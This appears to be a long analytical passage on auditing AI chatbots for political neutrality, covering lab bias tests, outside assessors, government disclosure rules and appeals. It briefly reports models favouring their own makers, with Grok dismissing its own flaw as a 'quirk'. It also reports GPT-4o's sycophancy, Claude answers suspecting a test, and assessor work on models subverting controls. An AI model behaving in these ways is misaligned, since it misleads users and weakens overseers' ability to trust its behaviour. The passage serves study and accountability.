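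These figures are weak evidence about neutrality. An extra haiku lowers the pass rate as much as taking a side on abortion. For this sort of reason, Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause on average. A model that broke the objectivity rule on one political question in five would still pass all three of three test questions about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The test conversations are simple everyday requests, whereas people often ask about politics in loaded terms.

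### One company in every role

OpenAI wrote the rule, the test and the grader's instructions. It used models such as GPT-5 to help write the conversations and rubrics, and GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers. GPT-5 Thinking also scored highest, though its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is only two percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 596 conversations. But a model that misreads a clause when answering a question will probably misread it the same way when grading.

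In OpenAI's defence, at least one researcher reviewed each conversation, and staff checked the grader's verdicts against human-labelled answers. The company also knows better than anyone what it meant. The greater danger is an assumption shared by everyone involved. If OpenAI's staff took a view's "level of acceptance" to mean acceptance among Americans, the rubrics, the grader and the model might all reflect that assumption, and the model would still have a very high pass rate.

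Outsiders could spot such an assumption in the rubrics, but not in the pass rate. Guo and Wolfe explain that the Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that adding rubrics made the grader more accurate. The rubrics on political questions therefore contain some of the interpretation that the Spec leaves out, so a critic should read them first.

SpecEval, the 2025 audit that cited GPT-4o's flattery, also checks companies' models against the rules those companies publish. It uses each company's own models as judges, so a company can hardly complain that a rival's model misjudged it. However, the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

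In a stress test also from 2025, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in the rules themselves. They wrote requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, gave them to models from several companies, and looked for the strongest disagreements. These often pointed to a contradiction or a gap in a company's rules. Before publishing a rule on Gaza, a lab could give the draft to several models and check whether they answer the same requests in the same way. If they don't, retraining the lab's own model won't fix the rule.

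### Knowing a rule and applying it

Giving a grader the text of a rule doesn't ensure that it will apply the rule as experienced people do. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested this with Wikipedia's NPOV policy. They took sentences that editors had rewritten to remove biased language, showed models either the original or the rewritten version of each, and asked them to label it biased or neutral. Guessing would have been right half the time.

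The best combination of model and instructions was right about 64% of the time. Including the policy's text in the instructions made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased and Mistral Medium too few, while GPT-4 made both errors about equally often. The models relied heavily on emotive words. GPT-4 flagged one sentence, which reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, for stating an opinion as a fact. But the sentence attributed the insult to the advertisement, as NPOV asks editors to do.

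GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were among them. It made about 14 changes per sentence, counting additions and removals, compared with the editors' four. Yet when 147 Americans compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. Its grammar and style fixes may have helped, since readers also found its versions more fluent.

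All of these models are very old, and current ones would probably do better. The editors' choices are also an imperfect standard. One editor changed a claim that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which is worse, while GPT-4 suggested "claims to treat". But the difference between editors and ordinary readers would matter however good the models became. Asking the public which answer seems neutral and checking whether an answer follows a rule are different tests, and a lab can't substitute one for the other.

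### Paired prompts

To test whether a model treats sides alike, Anthropic puts matching requests to it from opposite political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Some ask for a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, and others ask what research supports a position or whether the model would support a policy. The model answers each request separately. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checks three things:

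- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the request.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the differences among the top four as too small to matter. It ran Claude with the system prompt from its app, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up. A business that builds on Claude with its own system prompt can't assume that Claude's score applies to its product.

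The other two measures combine results for the two sides, so they can hide unequal treatment. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests. A model that added caveats to nearly every conservative essay and to no liberal ones would also score close to 50% on the first measure, and all of a model's refusals could fall on one side. A lab should report both rates separately for each side, which would be easy to do.

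Anthropic published the prompts and the grader's instructions for its test, so Stray and colleagues' description of the companies' tests as proprietary is unfair to this one. Anthropic also corrected Sonnet 4.5's rate for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35% in a dated note at the end of the article.

Anthropic also checked its grader against others. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time.

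Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's grading seems better, because giving one side an evasive answer and the other a full one is unequal treatment. Still, a lab that used GPT-5 as its grader would have reported a different result for the same answers.

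Anthropic's scores have since risen. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic announced scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The website did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

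It ran a small test of its own, in which a judge from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That is consistent with a very high score but can't confirm one, because a model that treated the sides alike only 92% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about one time in 20.

A score of 99% also leaves almost no room to measure improvement. Anthropic trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and rigour, which are nearly the same qualities the test measures. This training is sensible, but it makes the test weaker evidence about qualities the test leaves out.

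### The same question in five tones

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording for each topic ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. The questions on the Mexican border include one about why Americans are funding "racist border militarization" and one with the complaint that the country is "being invaded".

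GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a valid reason. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These numbers are hard to interpret alone because even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. A lab that uses such a scale should always publish the score of its ideal answers next to its model's.

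The breakdown by tone is more useful because it shows bias that a test with only polite questions would have missed. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect.

Anthropic's grader compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI's scores each answer against its own standard of complete coverage. If OpenAI's grader leans left, it may fail to detect a missing conservative argument.

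OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most responses are not about politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations in its Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. That is still a low rate, if the grader is right, but OpenAI's estimate allows for up to 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

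### Ask people on both sides

A model can treat two users identically and still favour one side. In this invented example, a Democrat and a Republican each ask a chatbot whether the government should tax the wealthy more, and get the same answer, word for word. Ten people on each side of the issue then rate their approval of the answer. "Strongly agree" counts as 1, "agree" as 0.75, "neutral" as 0.5, "disagree" as 0.25 and "strongly disagree" as 0.

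Suppose the answer is mostly a case for higher taxes. On the liberal side, four people strongly agree that they approve of it, four agree and two are neutral, so the average is (4 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.80. On the conservative side, two agree, three are neutral, four disagree and one strongly disagrees, so the average is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.40. The table compares this answer with two others, whose averages are also invented.

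| Answer given to both users | Equal depth and evidence? | Liberal approval | Conservative approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the case for higher taxes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A short paragraph for each side | Yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| "I can't discuss politics" | Yes, since there is none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Comparing depth and evidence reveals no problem with the slanted answer, because the two copies are the same. Balanced approval, the standard that Stray and colleagues propose, rules out the slanted answer and selects the two paragraphs. It also rules out the refusal, because both sides prefer the two paragraphs. The refusal has no gap, so an audit that measured only the gap would reward it.

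Conversely, a model might answer direct questions in a way that pleases both sides but write a brilliant speech for one party and a dull one for the other. Paired prompts would reveal that bias, so a lab needs both tests.

Stray and colleagues used lightly edited questions that people had posted on Reddit, with wording that ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. The table shows the average approval of five models' ordinary answers alongside the results of Anthropic's 2025 test. The two studies used different versions of the models, except for Meta's.

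| Developer | Even-handed pairs, 2025 | Liberal approval, 2026 | Conservative approval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The two methods roughly agree on which developers' models treat the sides least equally, which is some reason to believe both. But Claude and Gemini passed nearly every pair, and liberals still liked their answers more than conservatives did.

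Grok had the smallest average gap in approval between the two sides, but this doesn't show that it was the most neutral. On 95% of the issues, at least one other answer in the study could have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok also leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, so its leans partly cancelled out in the average. A lab should publish the gap on each issue, or at least average the gaps without regard to their direction.

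### A bias with no left or right

None of these tests would show whether a model protects the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested for this with 206 news stories, nearly all damaging or controversial, covering seven AI companies. The researchers gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, and asked about them in 25 ways, for example whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Judging models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

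A favourable answer from Grok about xAI does not by itself prove favouritism. Grok's answers may be favourable to every company, or the story may be minor. The researchers therefore estimated how much more favourable models' answers were to their own maker, after allowing for the model, the story, the wording of the question and the judge. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model's answers were entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to all others.

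xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. The researchers found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one case they gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's habit of consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on Israel and Gaza, and asked whether the user should change anything in response. Grok advised "No changes needed" and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk".

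These are averages over thousands of answers, and no user could have noticed the smaller effects in conversation. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and a separate check found no sign that they favoured their own makers. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included a suspicion that the question was a test.

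The study can't establish why the favouritism exists. A company might train for it deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its own staff's writing. Finke and Casper point out that under Claude's constitution, the model should be even-handed but also careful about harming Anthropic's reputation. A lab could resolve that tension in its published rule by requiring its model to treat the lab like any other company and to mention the conflict of interest when the subject comes up. It could then use the study's method to check whether the model follows the rule.

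### How an audit can mislead

Whoever chooses the topics strongly influences the score. Anthropic's 2025 test gave all its pairs equal weight, however often people ask about the subject. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. A model could be fair on abortion and still steer voters in a local contest that no auditor thought to test. A lab could reduce this risk by drawing some of its test questions from real use.

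Real use also includes long conversations and web searches. Anthropic's test covered only single replies to short prompts, and OpenAI's left out answers that depend on a search. Someone who asks about this week's events in Gaza will often get an answer based on search results, so a model could pass both tests and still give that person an answer slanted by the choice of sources.

Both companies also built their tests mainly around American politics. OpenAI's early results suggested that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. But a model can avoid all five faults by American standards and still put the political centre in the wrong place for another country. Many European conservatives would consider the midpoint between the two American parties on health care far to the right.

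Even within the United States, a single political scale does not describe the sides in every dispute. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide. Their method lets an auditor define the sides separately for each issue, so a test on Gaza could compare people who accept the accusation of genocide with people who reject it, regardless of party.

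The hardest problem is false balance on questions of fact. Anthropic's pairs include requests for the research that supports a position, and its grader checks whether both answers give evidence of similar strength. If the research overwhelmingly supports one side, honest answers will be unequal and may lose points. A near-perfect score on such pairs is a good sign only if the evidence is about equal or the grader allows for the difference.

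Balanced approval has a similar limit. Stray and colleagues only hypothesize that their standard would encourage accuracy in factual disputes. User complaints are not a reliable guide either. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin", although reasonable people disagree about that policy.

An auditor can deal with much of this by sorting the questions into factual and contested ones before testing. A question about what a UN commission concluded on Gaza has a correct answer, and the grader should check for it even if one side dislikes it. A question about whether Israel's conduct proves genocidal intent needs a fair account of the disagreement. A lab that sorts the questions itself could protect a slanted answer by calling the question factual, so it should publish the sorted list with a reason for each disputed entry.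 Outside auditors could then move a question to the other group and recalculate the score.

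## Let outsiders inspect and appeal

Anyone can test a public chatbot with paired prompts without the lab's permission. But if the answers lean to one side, the tester can't tell why from the answers alone. Finding the cause requires access that the lab must grant or a government must demand, and getting the fault fixed requires some form of appeal.

### Four levels of access

| What outsiders can see | What they can do with it | Which of the six questions it can settle |
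|---|---|---|
| The public model | Run tests, and repeat them after each update | Whether the output follows the rule, if the lab has published one |
| Published prompts and specs | Compare versions and look for vague or one-sided rules | Whether the rule is public, and whether its text has changed |
| Confidential documents | Compare internal guidance with the public rule | Who had a say, and whether anyone recorded reasons |
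| Training, with staff-like access | Trace a lean to the data or decision behind it | Whether changes in behaviour can be traced, and whether the lab's own tests are sound |

None of these levels settles the sixth question, whether an outsider can get a correction made, because an inspector may find a slanted rule and have no power to change it.

Confidential documents can reveal doubts that a public statement leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Outsiders know this because METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was allowed to read the private version. A lab's internal guidance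 on abortion could differ from its public rule in the same way.

An outside reader can also test a lab's argument. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Documents have limits too, since preference data can give a model a lean that nobody wrote down. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly disobey their developers, makes a similar point about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

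### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies, but agreeing on terms was harder. According to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

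Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

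| Assessor | Subject | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |
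| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reward-based training, and the systems that monitor models | METR publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
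| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the arrangements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

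METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report from inside Anthropic, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a far broader right than the one it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

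None of these assessments covers how a model treats contested moral or political questions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects: whether models misbehave, whether they could get away with it, and how fast AI is accelerating AI research. According to OpenAI, earlier outside testing of GPT-5 covered subjects such as deception, hacking and laboratory work. Transluce's assessment comes closest because it will judge OpenAI's tests for manipulation, and political persuasion can be manipulative, but it will not judge whether ChatGPT is fair on a question such as abortion.

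The labs' priorities are defensible, because a model that escapes its developers' control could do far more harm than a slanted answer about taxes. But neither lab can cite these assessors' work as evidence of neutrality.

The arrangements show that outsiders can work with the records a neutrality audit would need. Depending on what an evaluation requires, OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and may talk to the staff responsible.

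### What a neutrality audit would examine

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. The method is also well suited to claims of neutrality. A lab might claim that its instructions to raters and its preference data favour no side, and that nobody can change the model's political behaviour without approval.

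To check the instructions, an auditor would read every version, along with the answers staff gave when raters asked about hard cases, which are in effect unpublished rulings. The auditor would then swap the sides in each worked example. If raters have to mark down an answer that questions the motives of people who want more immigration, they should also have to mark down one that questions the motives of people who want less.

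To check the preference data, the auditor would draw a random sample of pairs in which one answer leans left and the other right. Suppose the raters chose the left-leaning answer in 240 of 400 pairs, or 60%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation. The raters may have been biased, but the left-leaning answers may also have been more accurate or better written. A panel with members from both sides could judge the same pairs for accuracy and quality without seeing the raters' choices. The auditor would also need to know β, the strength of the training penalty, to work out how much training amplified that 60%.

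An auditor should check approvals in both directions, much as financial auditors check accounts. The auditor would trace each change in the live system back to its approval, then check that staff made and tested each approved change as agreed. The first check would have exposed the unapproved edits to Grok's prompt. A sample is enough, because if 5% of changes had skipped approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

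Interviews would be harder to use. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps Apollo from publishing office gossip, but a similar rule could also block a rater's account of a supervisor's spoken instruction to mark down one side, if nobody else heard it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A neutrality audit should keep that right and let raters speak without their managers present.

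Such an audit should need far less redaction than METR's report did. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and instructions to raters about gun control would be unlikely to do that.

### When a government demands disclosure

No lab has to invite such an auditor, but a government can demand some of the same evidence as a condition of buying a model. Under President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user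 asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The White House budget office's guidance of 11 December 2025 requires vendors to supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user instructions and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of system prompts, of training that affects accuracy, and of tests for bias. The guidance sets no pass mark, and a vendor can largely comply by disclosing its choices. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data where practicable.

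Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a standard AI clause that included the two principles.

There is a good case for the disclosure rules. Buyers are entitled to know what they are buying, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise public comments on a regulation shouldn't get a summary with a hidden slant. The rules apply only to federal purchases, so a lab that dislikes them can still sell to everyone else. The rules also give companies a commercial reason to write down choices that many have kept private.

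The objection is that the government also defines neutrality, and the order's definition is not neutral. Its only example of a dogma is one the president's opponents tend to support. Its preamble lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as objectionable concepts, although researchers study both and a truthful answer may have to describe evidence for them. A lab that wants the contract may decide the safest answer is the one the administration would like, and a later administration could change the list.

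Officials have already applied these ideas too broadly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company "woke". That dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to allow its models' use in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not about slanted answers. A judge temporarily blocked the order the following month.

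A government could require disclosure without defining neutrality itself. Each vendor would state its own standard of neutrality and publish its test results, and agencies and the public could compare them. That would keep most of the benefit of disclosure and remove much of the temptation for vendors to please whoever is in office.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to this. It requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains they drew on most. They must also keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can demand, covering the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, and how the company selected and filtered its data. These duties cover many value choices without defining a fair answer.

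A voluntary code of practice adds to this for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a specification of the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

But the public sees only the summary of training content. Everything else goes to a regulator that is mainly concerned with safety and copyright and has no particular reason to check how a model handles abortion. The regulator has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

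### From a thumbs-down to an appeal

Neither set of rules gives a dissatisfied user a hearing. The labs' usual channel for complaints is a thumbs-down button under each answer. Such ratings can influence how a model behaves, and OpenAI's use of them in training helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But a user who clicks the button gets no decision or explanation. OpenAI also accepts comments on its Model Spec, but commenters have no right to a reply.

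Meta's Oversight Board works somewhat like a court for Facebook and Instagram. It is a panel of outside experts, funded by Meta through a trust, that began hearing cases in 2020. Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can ask the board to review the decision. The board's ruling on a post is binding, and it publishes its reasons, often with a minority's dissenting view. Its policy advice isn't binding, but Meta has to respond to it publicly.

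The board has changed at least one rule about a politically charged word. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other on Meta's platforms. In March 2024, at Meta's request, the board gave its advice, which was to end the blanket ban because the word has several meanings and people often use it in news reports and neutral discussion. Meta accepted much of the advice that July.

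However, the board hears very few cases. In 2021 users submitted more than a million appeals, and it decided 20. It also can't stop Meta from bypassing it. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the board later criticised the company for announcing the change hastily. Drawing on research by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, Abiri concludes that the board has improved transparency, but that dependence on Meta limits its independence, its access to data and its power to enforce its rulings.

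A chatbot would need a somewhat different appeals body from one that decides whether a post stays up or comes down. Reversing a single chatbot answer achieves little, so people would have to appeal against a rule or a pattern of answers.

Abiri proposes that rule-makers have a duty to answer petitions for change. If a user petitioned a lab to attribute every accusation of genocide in Gaza to whoever made it, the lab would have to respond to the substance by a published deadline and could not refuse by staying silent. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users petitioned each month, the lab would receive 5,000 petitions. Most would repeat the same few arguments, so the lab could group them by rule and answer each argument once, in public. An organised campaign would gain nothing by sending the same petition 4,000 times.

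If the lab refuses, the user should get an impartial second review. For private companies, Abiri suggests a separate appeals unit inside the firm, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The company must not be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears, and the reviewer must have guaranteed access to the records.

On Gaza, the reviewer could feasibly ask the model the question several hundred times, read the internal guidance and decide whether the answers follow the published rule. It is much harder to decide whether the rule itself is fair, and a reviewer who tried would replace the lab's opinion with their own. The reviewer could still check whether the lab had answered the petitioner's argument, and send the rule back if it hadn't.

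Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. With enough entries, outsiders could compare how often appeals from each side succeed. A difference wouldn't prove bias, because one side might send weaker appeals, but critics could read the appeals and argue about the reason for the difference. Wikipedia's arbitration cases allow this kind of scrutiny for rulings on editors' conduct.

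### Authority nobody granted

A lab could adopt all of this and still face the objection that nobody asked it to decide what millions of people hear about abortion. Abiri largely agrees, arguing that procedures borrowed from courts can justify how a company uses its power but not its right to have that power. The legal scholar Rory Van Loo makes the same point about corporations in general, whose authority doesn't come from the consent of the people they govern.

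A lab might reply that nobody elected AP either, and that a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. Switching helps less when one chatbot dominates, because people can't choose which chatbot their neighbours consult before an election or which one a government office uses to answer letters.

Abiri proposes that public institutions adopt the most consequential rules, for example through statutes or industry codes that a regulator supervises. The order on "woke AI" shows how this can go wrong. It has more public authority than any lab's rulebook because an elected president issued it, but Congress never voted on its definition of neutrality. A statute that legislators debated in the open would better meet Abiri's conditions, which include credible representation, public proceedings, and a duty to respond to objections. But the First Amendment would probably prevent the US government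 from requiring chatbots it doesn't buy to be politically balanced.

For now, a lab can reasonably claim to follow a fair procedure, but it should not claim that the procedure gives it the right to decide for everyone.

### How outside checks fail

In 2018, Facebook asked Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and his law firm to review complaints that it was biased against conservatives. Kyl's team interviewed 133 conservative politicians, groups and users. In 2019 the team reported the interviewees' concerns but did not test them against Facebook's data, so it could neither confirm the bias nor rule it out. One Republican senator called the report a smokescreen, while critics on the left objected that it made an unproven charge seem more credible. A chatbot audit that relied on interviews alone would probably also be inconclusive and draw criticism from both sides.

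Facebook also paid for that review. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the labs for their current work, although they use free computing. But according to an article that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, and conceded in the announcement that this is not how it should work. Anthropic also keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms that are new to its models. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

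Refusing payment doesn't make an assessor fully independent, because the lab still controls access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a useful protection. For neutrality audits, labs could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditor, preferably one that both liberals and conservatives would accept.

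Even a thorough, independent finding may change nothing. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may well act on them, but the public won't see all of them. A lab that commissions a neutrality audit could promise beforehand to answer every finding in public within 60 days and to rerun each failed test after the next update. Without such a promise, a slant that the audit accurately reports may stay in the model.

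## Find out whether openness earns trust

A neutrality audit can help users who never hear of it, if the lab fixes what the auditor finds. But a lab that publishes its rules, reasons and changes usually also hopes that people who dislike an answer will accept it more readily once they can see how the lab arrived at it, as Tyler found with police and courts. Researchers have tested similar hopes on readers of Wikipedia and the news, with mixed results.

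### Showing readers the history and the arguments

Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008), in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, showed people Wikipedia articles with a summary of how stable each article's text had been, how much of it anonymous users had written, and who had made the last edit. The researchers invented two versions of each summary, one reassuring and one worrying. The eight articles included "Shark", "Abortion" and "Scientology and celebrities". Participants rated, on a 7-point scale, how strongly they felt the article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles.

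The article's text stayed the same, but people who saw the reassuring history rated it higher than people who saw no history, and people who saw the worrying one rated it lower. The effect was about as large for weak articles as for good ones. Participants had to answer questions about the history before giving a rating, so the experiment shows how a history can affect people who study it, but doesn't measure how many readers would study it without being asked.

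*Your Process Is Showing* (Towne, Kittur and colleagues, 2013) tested how seeing the arguments behind an article affects readers' ratings of it. The excerpts came from four articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as controversial and given their highest quality grade. Each participant read an excerpt, either alone or followed by one of ten short discussions that the researchers had written in the style of real talk-page discussions. Participants then rated whether the article belonged in a collection of high-quality articles, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The analysis covered about 1,300 completed surveys.

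| What participants saw after the excerpt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 1.08 |
| A discussion without conflict | 0.61 |
| A conflict (average of six kinds) | −0.04 |
| A conflict that editors settled by collaborating | 0.61 |
| A complaint that other editors ignored | −1.13 |

Even a friendly discussion lowered the rating. Yet when asked directly, most participants who noticed an effect said the discussion had raised their opinion of the article and of Wikipedia. Only those who saw the ignored complaint tended to realise that their opinion of the article had fallen. Towne and colleagues suggest that the discussions may have made people read more critically, or made a polished article look unfinished. A lab that asks users whether its changelog makes them trust the model more could likewise get the wrong answer.

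Much of the loss of trust was probably unwarranted, because these were among Wikipedia's best articles. An unanswered complaint is a better reason to doubt an article. The researchers also chose fairly mild disputes, such as where Yasser Arafat was born, and avoided the one about calling him a terrorist. A more serious dispute, such as one about Gaza, might reduce trust more. A well-handled conflict reduced trust no more than a discussion without conflict, which is encouraging for a lab that records dissent. The lab should therefore publish its reply next to each objection.

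Few readers would see any of this in ordinary life. In 68% of the surveys, participants said they never read talk pages or didn't know what they were. In more than 85%, they agreed that Wikipedia's articles are accurate and trustworthy. These groups must overlap, so at least half of the responses came from people who trusted Wikipedia without ever reading a talk page. Their trust probably came from finding the articles useful.

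### Boxes that explain the news

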